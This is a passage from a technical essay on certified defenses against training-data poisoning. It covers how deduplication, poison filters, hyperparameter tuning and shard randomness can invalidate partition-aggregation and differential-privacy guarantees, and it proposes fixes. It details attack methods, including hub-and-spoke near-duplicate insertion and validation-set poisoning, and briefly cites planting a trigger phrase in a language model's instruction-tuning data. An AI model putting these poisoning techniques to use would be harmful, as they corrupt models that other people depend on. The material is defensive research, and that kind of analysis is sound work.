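Most pipelines then join matching pairs into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C do not match. Pipelines differ in which document they keep from each cluster. The Somali pipeline keeps the longest, and the one in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) keeps whichever it processed first. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a ranking by source priority and document quality.

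### One template against twelve shards

A spam filter with 250 shards is trained on emails that include twelve order confirmations from the same shop. Each confirmation has 100 shingles from a shared template and 20 of its own, so any two have a similarity of 100/140, or 0.71. This is below the deduplication threshold of 0.8, so all twelve stay, and a hash function puts them in twelve different shards.

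The attacker inserts the bare template. Its similarity to each confirmation is 100/120, or 0.83, so it is a near-duplicate of all twelve. Suppose that the vote on a test email is 150 to 100 for spam, which again gives a radius of 25. How much of it remains depends on the deletion rule:

| Rule | Confirmations deleted | Template stays | Classifiers that can change | Remaining radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
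| Delete-all | 12 | no | 12 | 2 |
| Keep the longest | 11 | no | 11 | 2 |
| Keep the first processed (the template) | 12 | yes | 13 | 1 |

The last column is 25 divided by the reach, assuming that no other insertion does more damage. In the last row, the template also enters a shard of its own, so two such insertions could switch 26 votes, enough to change the result.

DPA's theorem still holds for the dataset that the classifiers train on. But if D(T) is T after deduplication, its guarantee depends on |D(T) ⊖ D(U)|, while the threat model limits only |T ⊖ U|. Here a one-sample difference before deduplication becomes a difference of 11 to 13 samples afterwards, depending on the rule. Removing a sample can have the same effect. If the clean dataset contained the template, deleting it would bring the confirmations back.

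Each affected classifier loses one email out of about 40, which will rarely change its vote. A delete-all rule could do more harm when it removes a whole category. Suppose a bank's 500 genuine notices all follow one template, and phishing emails imitate them loosely. One inserted template would make the rule delete all 500 notices, which would affect about 216 of the 250 shards and leave phishing emails as the only training examples in the bank's style. No published experiment has tested this.

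### Duplicates that always share a shard

Exact deduplication does not weaken the guarantee if each sample is assigned to a shard by hashing the same content that defines a duplicate. All copies of a sample then fall into the same shard, so whether a copy is deleted depends only on samples in that shard. Deduplicating the whole dataset therefore gives the same result as splitting it first and deduplicating each shard. Levine and Feizi define the training set as a set, so exact copies already count as one sample.

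The hash function ignores the label, so a mislabelled copy of an image lands in the same shard as the original. If the hash included the label, the two could land in different shards. Keep-one deduplication might then keep the mislabelled copy instead of the original, which would change two classifiers and cut a radius of 25 to 12. A single change can't affect more than two classifiers here, because each group of exact copies has only one survivor before and after the change.

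This limit assumes that the choice of survivor depends only on the group. Datatrove, a widely used text-processing library, picks a survivor at random by default, according to *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026). If a program uses one stream of random numbers for all these choices, an extra group near the start of the data shifts every later draw and could change survivors in all the shards. Choosing the copy with the smallest hash of its full record avoids this.

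The same argument covers duplicates defined by a normalized form of the text, for example after lowercasing it and collapsing the spaces. Two of the largest groups of identical documents that *CMASS* (2026) lists for the web corpus ClimbMix contain the same visible text and differ by a single whitespace byte. These two versions will probably land in different shards if the defender hashes the raw text, but they always land in the same shard if the defender hashes the normalized text, which makes deduplication on the normalized form harmless. The normalization must be a fixed function of the document, because a rule that depends on the rest of the corpus, such as stripping its most frequent lines, would be another shared step.

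Similarity thresholds break the argument because A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. A hash function that keeps all near-duplicates together must therefore send every document in a chain of near-duplicates to the same shard, and such chains connect almost all documents. For example, changing one word in the middle of a 200-word document alters 5 of its 196 five-word shingles, which leaves a similarity of 191/201, or 0.95. Any 200-word document can thus be turned into any other, one word at a time, with every step's similarity at or above 0.8, so the hash function would have to put all 200-word documents in the same shard.

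Weighting documents by cluster size causes a related problem. The pipeline in *Fine PT-PT Web* gives a higher training weight, up to a cap, to the document it keeps from a larger duplicate cluster. An inserted near-copy can then change the weight of a document in another shard, even if it causes no deletions.

### An attack on deduplication before private training

Debenedetti and colleagues built the closest demonstrated case, against differential privacy. A randomized algorithm 𝒜 is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

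$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S') \in O] + \delta$$

With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, adding or removing one person's record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 7.5 the factor is about 1,800, so the guarantee protects very little. The standard method for neural networks, DP-SGD, limits how much each training example can influence each update and adds random noise. Like DPA's guarantee, DP-SGD's applies to the dataset it receives.

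The attacker wants to know whether a certain image x, the target, was in the training set. Debenedetti and colleagues insert images around it in what they call a hub-and-spoke pattern. The target is the hub, and each inserted image is a spoke that is a near-duplicate of the target but not of the other spokes. They attacked imagededup, a popular library that compares images by the cosine similarity of their features and uses a threshold of α = 0.9 by default. If the target's features are the list (1, 0, …, 0), spoke i gets

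$$e_i = (\alpha,\, 0, \dots, 0,\, \sqrt{1-\alpha^2},\, 0, \dots, 0)$$

with the second nonzero number in a different position for each spoke. Every spoke then has a similarity of α = 0.9 to the target and α² = 0.81 to the other spokes. To find images with these features, they adjusted pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent.

Keep-one deduplication leaves one image of the group if the target is in the dataset, and all the spokes if it isn't. The spokes carry a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern, which makes them easy to memorize, so the attacker can tell from the model's predictions whether the model trained on them. With eight spokes per target on CIFAR-10, the attack identified 96.0% of the targets that were in the training set, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A standard attack without the inserted images identified 6.5%.

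In the test of private training, 256 near-duplicates of one CIFAR-10 image were added to the dataset, which was then deduplicated and used to train 128 models with DP-SGD. Only some of the models had that image in their original data. The datasets with and without it differ in one image before deduplication and in 256 afterwards.

| ε that DP-SGD's analysis gives | ε that the attack measured (lower bound) |
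|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

DP-SGD's proof and the code had no errors, but the proof did not cover the step before training. The measured values are lower bounds, since a better attack might extract more.

### From private training to the vote

Both proofs count changes after deduplication, but the attacker makes changes before it, so deduplication invalidates both. The attacker also doesn't need to know the code exactly. Debenedetti and colleagues found that most of the spokes still worked when the attacker's guess of the threshold was off by up to 2%, so slightly randomizing the threshold would not stop the attack.

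The geometry carries over with the roles reversed. A poisoner who wants to damage a vote inserts the hub, and clean images serve as the spokes. If m clean images all have a similarity of c to one another, a hub in the middle has a similarity of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\,c}{m}}$$

to each of them. For twelve images and a threshold of 0.9, a suitable hub exists once c reaches about 0.793. So the code may treat twelve images as distinct, since 0.793 is well below 0.9, and still delete them after one insertion. The attacker would have to find an image with the hub's features, as Debenedetti and colleagues did for their spokes.

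An attack on the vote can't reuse the 256 inserted images. They would count as 256 insertions, more than a vote over 250 shards can ever certify. They also wouldn't help the attacker, because adding the hub makes the code delete the attacker's own spokes, which only undoes their insertion. The clean dataset itself therefore has to contain the spokes.

The simplest of the privacy attacks also leaves the voting guarantee intact, because each inserted copy can change only one classifier when shards are assigned by content. Debenedetti and colleagues tested the attack against exact deduplication that deletes every copy of a duplicated example. By inserting one mislabelled copy of each target, they recognized 98.0% of the targets that were in the training set, at a false alarm rate of 0.01%.

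The privacy attacker also only has to detect whether a model memorized a few odd images, while an attacker trying to change the vote needs at least 26 classifiers to change their answer because each lost perhaps one clean sample. The experiments therefore show that deduplication can invalidate a proof and that an attacker can exploit this in private training, but they are only weak evidence that an attacker could overturn a vote this way.

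### A bound on what deduplication can change

Hu and colleagues derive their bounds for scaling and principal components, given earlier, from a general framework. Each bound has two parts: the largest number of other records that a change to one record can affect (Δ∞), and the furthest that any of them can move (Δ₂). They also define a "smooth" version of differential privacy, which covers pairs of datasets in which every record may have moved, provided the total distance stays within a given limit.

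Combining the two gives a guarantee for the whole pipeline. The simplest case is the Laplace mechanism, which publishes a statistic after adding random noise. With the other constants set to one, a guarantee of ε for the mechanism alone becomes

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon\,(1 + \Delta_2\,\Delta_\infty)$$

for preprocessing and mechanism together.

Their deduplication rule deletes records only from what they call good clusters. A group of points within a distance η of some record x is a good cluster if no other record lies within 3η of x. The code keeps x and deletes the rest of the cluster. Deleting a record counts as moving it by 1, so Δ₂ = 1. If B is the largest good cluster in any dataset under consideration, Δ∞ is 2|B| when one record replaces another and |B| when a record is inserted or deleted. If the largest good cluster has 13 records, an insertion or deletion therefore raises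 ε from 1 to at most 14.

The vote's guarantee depends only on how many partitions an insertion affects, so with a reach of 13, a vote radius of 25 covers one insertion, as in the spam example.

The bound holds only for the kinds of datasets the analyst assumed. Hu and colleagues give the worst case, in which n records are all within η of a point x but at least η from one another. Adding x to this dataset causes deduplication to delete all n records, when it would otherwise delete none. They consider such datasets to be of little practical interest and suggest that the algorithm check for them with a noisy test, like the one they use for principal components, and refuse to give an output if it finds one.

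They also argue that Δ∞ is usually small, because near-duplicates typically make up less than a tenth of a text dataset. But a tenth of 50,000 documents is 5,000, and all of them could share one template and form a single cluster.

Privacy researchers have since paid more attention to the steps before training. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) describes a public register in which organizations would have to state whether their privacy accounting covers data cleaning and tuning. In *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) provide tools that add up the privacy loss of a pipeline that may include preprocessing. A poisoning certificate could come with a similar statement of whether it covers preprocessing.

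### Filters that remove poison

Running a poison filter before partition aggregation can invalidate the aggregation's proof, because filters usually score a sample by its relation to others. A defender might still combine the two to get two layers of protection.

Activation clustering, for example, trains an initial model on all the data, groups the samples by their activations in that model, and uses each group's size to decide whether to delete it. Debenedetti and colleagues added ten copies of a CIFAR-10 image and set the threshold at eleven, so that the original's presence would change the decision for its whole group. The original was never in a group below the threshold, but it was in only 70.0% of the groups that reached it, because other clean images had also joined the copies. In an ensemble, the larger problem is that the initial model depends on every sample. One insertion could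 therefore change the groups anywhere in the dataset, so its reach is k.

A filter can also penalize an honest participant. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model by sending in updates computed on their own data. The defense FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates are too similar, on the assumption that similar updates come from coordinated attackers. Debenedetti and colleagues added a malicious client with 50 photos of the person who dominated an honest client's data. FoolsGold then suppressed both clients, which let the attacker tell with 85% accuracy whether the honest client was taking part. A comparison attack with much more information about the other clients reached 67.5%.

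Recent filters also delete a lot of clean data. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tests a filter for spoken commands that usually removed more than 98% of the poison but also up to 8% of the clean recordings. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests a filter on clean captioned images drawn equally from several sources, and the filter deleted 5.73% of the images from one source and 41.42% from another. Because these filters delete so much, an attacker who can influence one can affect many samples.

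A filter that scores each document independently is much safer. Suppose the filter scores documents by their share of misspelled words and deletes the 10% with the highest scores. One inserted document can push at most one other across the cutoff, so at most two classifiers change and a radius of 25 becomes 12. With a fixed cutoff, such as 30% misspelled words, an inserted document doesn't affect which others are kept, so the full radius remains. If the score comes from a model trained on the whole dataset, one inserted document may change every score.

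### Clusters in real training sets

The amount of duplication varies widely between corpora. The pipeline in *Wieszcz-XIX* deleted 418 of 298,102 documents. These belonged to 411 clusters, so no cluster can have had more than nine members. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) applies one recipe to two collections from the same crawler and finds 22.4% duplicates in the Armenian collection and 0.9% in the Russian. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, reports that exact deduplication alone removed 66% of the documents and left 12.7 billion. Some clusters of near-duplicates among the remaining documents had 500 or more members, and the developers processed these clusters separately.

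Clusters of duplicates are small on average, even where the largest are huge. *Institutional Books* (2026) found that clusters of duplicate paragraphs in a large collection of scanned library books had 2.42 members on average. But about 1.7 million clusters had between five and ten members, and the two largest consisted of variations on the same notice about library fines. A certificate has to account for the largest cluster, because the attacker chooses which cluster to target.

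These figures describe the clusters that the code found, which limit the effect of removing a document. In the Polish corpus, deleting one document could change at most nine shards. The effect of inserting a document depends instead on how many surviving documents resemble a common hub, which deduplication reports don't normally count. Data from the Polish corpus suggest that such families are common, since 180 of 2,944 sampled documents (about 6%) still had at least half of their content in the training portion after deduplication. Bare templates like the one in the spam example also occur without an attacker. The largest group of exact duplicates in ClimbMix is a research portal's page template with an empty title field, which the crawler apparently captured without the content.

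The recent work closest to an attack on a vote through deduplication concerns neighbouring problems:

- *Data Duplication* (2025) studies attackers who add copies of existing samples to a training set to interfere with machine unlearning, the removal of a sample's influence from a trained model.
- *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tests exact deduplication as a defense for systems that look up images and text before answering. It weakened an attack that inserted identical copies but had no effect on one that used newly generated images.
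- *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (2024) shows that attackers can make standard versions of this kind of similarity search miss matches if the parameters are poorly chosen.

The last result suggests that an attacker who knows the hash functions might also control which documents a pipeline treats as duplicates. Projects often publish the random seeds for those functions.

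### Deduplicating inside shards, against a list, or with a cap

The simplest fix is to split first and remove near-duplicates inside each shard. DPA's theorem then applies unchanged. With 250 shards, two near-duplicates land in the same shard only 0.4% of the time, so most copies in small clusters remain. They matter less than they would in a single training set, because each classifier trains on only one shard. Large clusters shrink a great deal. A template with 5,000 copies has about 20 in each shard, and keeping one per shard leaves 250.

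Olmo 3's data pipeline used a similar order of steps, though it prepared data for a single model and had no certificate to protect. It removed exact duplicates across the whole corpus, then split the corpus into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately. That still reduced the 12.7 billion documents to 9.8 billion.

The second repair compares every sample with a trusted list instead of with the rest of the dataset. The list might contain known page templates or the project's test questions. Whether a sample is kept then depends only on the sample and the list, so the reach stays at one. However, this method finds only duplicates of items on the list, and someone has to compile the list from sources the attacker can't influence, which rules out using the most frequent pages in the project's own crawl.

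Some existing methods come close to this rule. *Beam Model Technical Report* ranks sources, so a document from a trusted source could always be kept over a duplicate from the open web. But an untrusted document can still cause another in a different shard to be removed. *SAGE* (2026) uses an encoder trained on separate data to compare each training image with a small set of examples that a person has verified as clean or poisoned. This would fit the rule if the verified set were fixed in advance, but someone typically assembles it by inspecting a sample of the possibly poisoned dataset, so an insertion could change which images end up in it.

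In the third repair, the defender keeps global deduplication and proves a limit on how many documents one insertion can delete. The bound below is derived here, not taken from a published result. The Jaccard distance 1 − J obeys the triangle inequality, so two documents that each have a similarity of at least 0.8 to a third document have a similarity of at least 0.6 to each other. For each existing document, the defender counts how many existing documents have a similarity of at least 0.6 to it, including itself. If M is the largest of these counts, any document the attacker inserts can be a near-duplicate of at most M existing documents.

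Under delete-all, a document that the attacker leaves alone changes status only if it is a near-duplicate of one that the attacker added or removed. Documents that have near-duplicates are themselves absent from the final dataset, so r changes alter at most rM shards. The certified radius is therefore at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\bar\rho(x)}{M} \right\rfloor$$

In the spam example, M is 12, and the radius falls from 25 to 2. The defender can compute M on a dataset that already contains poison, because the argument works in both directions.

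Computing M requires an exhaustive search at the lower threshold. The MinHash setting from the Polish corpus would find only about 13% of the pairs with a similarity of 0.6, and any missed pair could make M too small. A single popular template can also push M above the vote radius and leave no guarantee. For images with a cosine threshold of 0.9, the corresponding lower threshold is 0.62, and a set of photographs in ten classes probably contains many pairs above that.

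For most classifiers, the best choice is to remove exact duplicates by a hash of the normalized text, assign shards by the same hash, and remove near-duplicates inside each shard. A trusted list can handle templates that appear in every shard. The cap makes sense mainly for corpora with little repetition, where M may be only two or three, and for projects that can't reorder their steps.

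## Choosing hyperparameters with data the attacker can touch

Even with sound shards, the defender still has to choose hyperparameters, the settings that a training algorithm doesn't learn by itself. These include the learning rate (the size of each training step), the network's architecture, the data augmentation, the number of passes through the data, and the number of shards k. Most projects train with several candidate configurations, score each on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training, and use the best one. The defender usually makes this choice once for all the base classifiers, so if a few poisoned samples change which configuration scores best, every base classifier trains with different settings and the reach is k.

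Levine and Feizi state their theorem for a fixed base classifier, hash function and ensemble size, and some of their settings came from outside their data. For MNIST they copied RotNet's training parameters except for horizontal flips, which they dropped because mirroring a digit can change its meaning. But they gave each shard its own random seed after finding that this made the classifiers' outputs less alike and the vote more accurate.

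### A lead of seven validation answers

Suppose a defender with 250 shards compares learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01. For each rate, the code trains all 250 classifiers, tests them on the same 1,000 validation images, and scores the rate by the average number of correct answers per classifier. The higher rate scores 352 and the lower one 345, so the code picks the higher rate, as it would in a tie. On one test image, the classifiers trained at the higher rate vote 150 to 100 for "cat", which gives a radius of 25. The classifiers trained at the lower rate would have voted 132 to 118 for "dog".

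If the validation images come from the same untrusted source as the training images, the attacker can poison them directly. Inserting or deleting one validation image narrows the lead by at most one answer. An insertion does this when all 250 classifiers trained at the lower rate get the image right and all those trained at the higher rate get it wrong. Seven changes can therefore produce at most a tie, which the higher rate wins, but eight could switch the choice to the lower rate. All 250 classifiers would then train at that rate and the prediction would become "dog", although the attacker changed no shard.

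With several candidates, let S_a be the winner's score and S_j the score of rival j. If the winner also wins ties, the number of validation changes that cannot alter the choice is

$$r_{\text{val}} = \left\lfloor \min_{j \neq a}\,(S_a - S_j) \right\rfloor$$

By the conditional guarantee, the certified radius is then the smaller of this number and the vote radius, or 7 in the example. A flipped label can take a correct answer from the winner and give one to the rival, so only three flips are safe. Both numbers rely on a hash of each image to decide whether it goes to validation or to a shard. If the code instead held out every tenth image in the file, one insertion could move many images between validation and the shards.

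An attacker can still affect the scores when the validation set is protected, because the models being scored train on the shards. One poisoned training sample changes one shard, and so one classifier at each rate. In the worst case, that shard's classifier at the higher rate drops from 352 correct answers to none, and the one at the lower rate rises from 345 to 1,000. The higher rate's lead then shrinks by 1,007 answers in total, or about 4 when averaged over 250 classifiers. An average lead of 7 is large enough to withstand one such change but not two.

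In general, let n be the number of validation images, and let a_i and b_i be the correct answers of shard i's classifier at the winning and the rival setting. The choice survives r poisoned training samples if

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in I_r}(a_i + n - b_i) \;\le\; S_a - S_b$$

for every rival, where I_r contains the r shards with the largest terms. When two settings score almost the same, r is roughly k times the lead in accuracy. Here the lead is 0.7 percentage points, and 250 times 0.007 is 1.75, which rounds down to 1. Keeping the full radius of 25 would take a lead of about 11 points.

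Real attacks would need far more samples than these worst cases. A single bad training image usually changes a classifier's score by a few answers, not hundreds. A poisoned validation image affects the score directly, but it helps the attacker only to the extent that the two groups of classifiers disagree about it. If 60% of the classifiers at the lower rate and 40% of those at the higher rate give the label the attacker chose, each image narrows the lead by 0.2 answers, and reversing a lead of 7 takes 36 images. That is more than the 25 changes the vote could certify anyway. But a search over dozens of configurations often ends with two almost tied, and six such images would reverse a lead of one answer.

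### Experiments on poisoned tuning

Published work has mostly studied how poisoned training data shift a choice made on clean validation data. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, examined regularization, a penalty on large weights whose strength λ the defender has to set. They model the attack as a contest over the same validation error:

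$$\min_{\lambda}\,\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{val}},\, w^*) \quad\text{where}\quad w^* = \arg\min_w L(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, \lambda,\, w)$$

The model learns its weights w from the training set D_tr and the poisoned points D_p. The attacker chooses the poisoned points to maximize the validation loss L, and the defender chooses the hyperparameter λ to minimize it. In a tiny synthetic dataset with 16 clean training points per class, the best λ varied widely with the location of a single poisoned point.

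The main experiments used logistic regression and small neural networks to separate two classes of images, with 5,000 training images and up to 35% poison. For logistic regression, the chosen λ rose with the amount of poison and then levelled off, since a stronger penalty limits how far the poison can push the weights. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead chose λ on clean data and kept it fixed, the attacks raised the error much more. A very large fixed λ resisted the attacks but lowered accuracy when there was no poison. Choosing λ on a small trusted validation set worked well with and without poison.

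A λ that responds to poison is useful for a single model, but it invalidates the certificate of an ensemble whose models all share it. The experiments don't show how easily an attacker could exploit this, because they used single models, a clean validation set and at least 350 poisoned images, or 7% of the training set. They do give a reason to avoid cross-validation, which uses each part of the dataset in turn as validation data, because this puts poison in both the training and validation data of every split.

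*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on regression models, identifies another hyperparameter that is hard to choose. Most defenses for these models need to know what fraction of the data is poisoned, and a wrong estimate can harm the model even on clean data. Partition aggregation doesn't need this number.

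Other work shows how much an attacker could gain from a switched setting. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) planted a trigger phrase in the examples used to fine-tune a language model. The poison was 92.8% effective after ten passes through the data. Stopping after two passes cut that to 21.4% but lowered validation accuracy by 4.5%, and training for ten passes at a tenth of the learning rate cut it to 29.9% but lowered accuracy by 8.0%. A defender who maximizes validation accuracy would therefore pick the settings that suit the attacker, even if nobody had tampered with the selection. Keeping the model with the highest validation accuracy does help against attacks that aim to lower a model's overall accuracy. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) treats it as a defense against them, and notes that even developers who don't suspect an attack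 do it.

Defenders can also tune hyperparameters for robustness. *Mithridates* (2023), by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, searches for configurations that force an attacker to poison more of the data. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) objects that the attacker simulated in this search can't adapt to the configuration the defender picks. A certificate has to hold against attackers who adapt to that configuration.

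### Stopping each classifier separately

Developers often save a copy of the model after every pass through the data and keep the one that does best on the validation set. *Don't stop me now* (2026) notes that the validation score then effectively determines which model is kept. Unlike a shared learning rate, the stopping time can be different for each base classifier. If the validation set is trusted, a classifier's stopping time depends only on its own shard and on trusted data, so the reach stays at one and the full radius remains.

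If the attacker can change the shared validation set, one inserted image is used in deciding when to stop training each of the 250 classifiers. Validation scores after neighbouring passes often differ by only an answer or two, so some classifiers will almost always be one answer away from a different stopping time. The defender can count these classifiers. Suppose that five changes to the validation set could alter the stopping time of at most 18 classifiers. An attack of size five, however it is split between the shards and the validation set, then changes at most 23 votes, 18 through stopping times and five through the shards. A vote with a radius of 25 withstands this attack.

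An untrusted validation set is also a poor check on quality. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that early stopping is unlikely to correct for systematic label errors that appear in both the training and validation sets.

### What tuning costs in differential privacy

Tuning causes a similar problem in private training. If a developer trains with 20 configurations, DP-SGD gives each run a privacy guarantee of ε, but the choice of the best model depends on all 20 runs. Keeping the best of m runs can raise the privacy loss to as much as mε. For example, suppose the runs fail independently, and adding one person's record makes each failure e^ε times less likely. The best of m runs fails only if all m fail, which the record makes e^(mε) times less likely.

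Liu and Talwar (2019) proved in *Private Selection from Private Candidates* that if each run is ε-differentially private and the code draws the number of runs from a geometric distribution, releasing the best run is 3ε-differentially private. With ε = 1, one person's record can make an outcome at most about 20 times as likely, whereas the factor could reach 485 million if the number of runs were fixed at 20.

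In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2022) extended the result to the form of privacy accounting that developers commonly use for DP-SGD. They also gave an example of why tuning without any protection is unsafe, in which the best regularization strength for a simple classifier depends on whether the data contain certain outliers, so publishing the chosen strength can reveal their presence. They proved that, under certain assumptions, tuning leaks only a modest amount as long as every candidate run is private.

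A vote has no random noise to hide a switched configuration, so these bounds don't carry over. But a similar condition does help, namely that every candidate has a certificate of its own. The following guarantee is a short derivation from the DPA theorem. Suppose that the ensembles for all the candidate configurations return the same class for x, and that configuration j gives a vote radius of ρ̄_j(x). The prediction then stands against

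$$\min_j\, \bar\rho_j(x)$$

insertions or deletions, whichever configuration the selection picks. Each ensemble keeps its prediction under an attack of that size, so it doesn't matter if the attacker controls the choice completely. If the lower learning rate had given a vote of 140 to 110 for "cat", the test image would have a radius of 15, even though the choice of learning rate survives only one poisoned training sample. In the original example the lower rate gives "dog", so this guarantee does not apply. The extra computation is small if the tuning has already trained every candidate ensemble.

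### Choosing the number of shards

The number of shards, k, is an especially tempting setting to choose from results, because it trades accuracy against the largest possible radius. Levine and Feizi plot a separate curve of certified accuracy for each k, and each curve is valid for an ensemble with that k. But taking the highest curve at each attack size doesn't describe any single deployable defense. With 50 and 250 shards on CIFAR-10, for example, it would credit one defense with the accuracy of the 50-shard ensemble and the largest possible radius of the 250-shard ensemble.

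Picking the best ensemble separately for each test image doesn't solve this. Suppose an ensemble with 50 shards votes 45 to 5 for "cat", a radius of 20, while one with 250 shards votes 145 to 105 for "dog", a radius of 19 after the tie correction. A rule that picks the ensemble with the larger radius returns "cat" and appears to certify 20 changes. But one inserted image can switch a vote in each ensemble. The votes become 44 to 6 and 146 to 104, the radii become 19 and 20, and the rule returns "dog", so its true radius is zero.

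A defender can also choose one k for all inputs by comparing certified accuracy at some target size ρ on trusted images. Poison in the shards can still affect this comparison, but only to a limited extent, because one change to the training set moves an image's radius by at most one. After r ≤ ρ changes, an ensemble's certified accuracy at ρ therefore lies between its original values at ρ + r and ρ − r. So an ensemble with 50 shards will still have higher certified accuracy at ρ than one with 250 if its original value at ρ + r is above the other's original value at ρ − r.

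According to the published medians on CIFAR-10, for example, at least half the images have a radius of 8 or more with 50 shards, while fewer than half have a radius of 6 or more with 250 shards. If the target radius is 7, the choice of 50 shards survives at least one change. The full curves might show that it survives more.

Wang and Feizi looked for a practical way to set k on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels:

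| Shards (k) | Accuracy of one base classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Right class among the vote's top 100 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53% | 52.53% | 97.03% | 0 |
| 3 | 32.88% | 35.92% | 92.70% | 1 |
| 4 | 24.02% | 32.06% | 91.95% | 2 |
| 9 | 15.40% | 23.57% | 86.85% | 4 |
| 16 | 10.93% | 18.29% | 83.17% | 8 |

Splitting the data into even three shards lowered accuracy on the exact class by almost 17 points, though it lowered accuracy much less on the easier task of naming 100 candidates. Voting improved on the base classifiers, but not by enough to make up for weak ones. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest estimating the largest usable k as the size of the dataset divided by the number of samples one model needs for acceptable accuracy. If a model needs 160,000 images, the estimate for ImageNet is eight. The defender can find how many samples a model needs by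 training single models on small fractions of the data. This takes little compute, since one base model for k = 16 took 0.2 hours to train, compared with 2.9 hours for the whole ensemble.

Estimating those fractions from the project's own training set adds another shared step, and a different k would move most samples to new shards. The trial runs should use trusted data or a similar public dataset instead.

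### Fixed settings, trusted data and choices inside shards

Fixing the settings in advance keeps the full radius and requires no computation. The defender can take them from published work on other data or derive them from a rule. Wang and Feizi, for example, divide the width of the network by the square root of k, so the architecture follows from k without a search. However, settings designed for a full dataset may work badly on a shard of 200 images. The defender also has to avoid adjusting them after seeing the ensemble's results, because the adjusted settings would depend on the shards.

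Selection on trusted data keeps the full radius only if the candidate models also train on trusted data. A defender with 1,200 trusted images could train on 200 of them, to imitate a shard, and validate on the other 1,000. If a defender with fewer images uses all of them for validation and trains the candidates on the shards, the radius in the example drops from 25 to 1. A larger trusted validation set can also raise test error. It did in two of the three image tasks that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested, because the attacker knew those images and could optimize the poison against them.

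If there are no trusted data, the defender can choose each shard's settings using only that shard's data. The code holds out 40 of a shard's 200 images, compares the candidates on them, and then retrains on all 200 with the best one. DPA's theorem then applies unchanged. But accuracy measured on 40 images has a standard error of about 7.5 points when the true value is 35%. That is precise enough to rule out a learning rate that fails outright, but not to pick the better of two good ones. The defender also can't choose k this way, because it must be fixed before the shards exist.

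The shards can also vote on a common configuration, each using its own held-out images. If 140 shards prefer the higher learning rate and 110 the lower, the choice survives 15 changed votes, so the 150-to-100 vote keeps a radius of 15. A corrupted shard can change only one vote, whereas a single corrupted classifier in the earlier example could shift the average score by four answers, so that choice survived only one change. The vote also combines 250 small comparisons, so it can detect smaller differences than any one shard can.

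For most projects, the best starting point is to use published settings and to tune within each shard any setting whose best value is uncertain because the shards are small. Having the shards vote on a common configuration is worth the extra work when the candidates differ enough to produce a clear majority.

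## Training that does not give the same model twice

Training a network twice on the same 200 images with the same settings can produce two networks that classify some test images differently. The DPA theorem requires a deterministic base classifier because otherwise the vote from an unchanged shard could still change. The importance of this variation depends on what the defender promises and on whether one shard's data can influence the randomness in another shard's training.

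### Sorting and seeding each shard

DPA treats each base classifier as a function of an unordered set of samples, but stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, depends on their order because it adjusts the weights after each small batch. An attacker could exploit this if, for example, the code shuffles the whole dataset with a fixed seed and then hashes the samples into shards. Inserting one image changes the shuffled order of the others. All but one of the shards still contain the same images, but in a new order, so all k classifiers may change.

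Levine and Feizi prevent this by sorting each shard just before training. They compare images pixel by pixel and then by label, so the order depends only on what the shard contains. They also set a random seed at the start of each shard's training, which determines random choices such as the starting weights and how images are cropped.

The seed is the shard's index, but any fixed list of seeds would satisfy the theorem, including one seed for all the shards. Levine and Feizi compared the two options:

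| Ensemble | Base accuracy, one seed | Base accuracy, own seeds | Vote accuracy, one seed | Vote accuracy, own seeds | Median radius, one seed | Median radius, own seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DPA, 1,200 shards | 76.21% | 76.97% | 95.33% | 95.85% | 443 | 448 |
| MNIST, SS-DPA, 3,000 shards | 59.33% | 57.65% | 91.60% | 93.90% | 663 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10, DPA, 250 shards | 34.96% | 35.17% | 55.24% | 55.65% | 5 | 5 |
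| GTSRB, DPA, 100 shards | 34.74% | 35.64% | 54.98% | 55.90% | 3 | 4 |

Separate seeds made the vote more accurate in every DPA experiment, though often only slightly. Levine and Feizi suggest that a single seed gives every classifier the same sequence of random crops, which may bias them all in the same way when the shards are small. The classifiers then tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct. The effect is clearest in the SS-DPA row, where separate seeds made the individual classifiers less accurate, which Levine and Feizi could not explain, but made their vote more accurate. The median radius was larger with one seed, probably because similar classifiers win by wider margins when they are right.

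### Why identical runs diverge

A seed controls only the random numbers a program draws. Most of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Training code usually stores numbers with at most about seven significant digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 before adding 1 gives 1.

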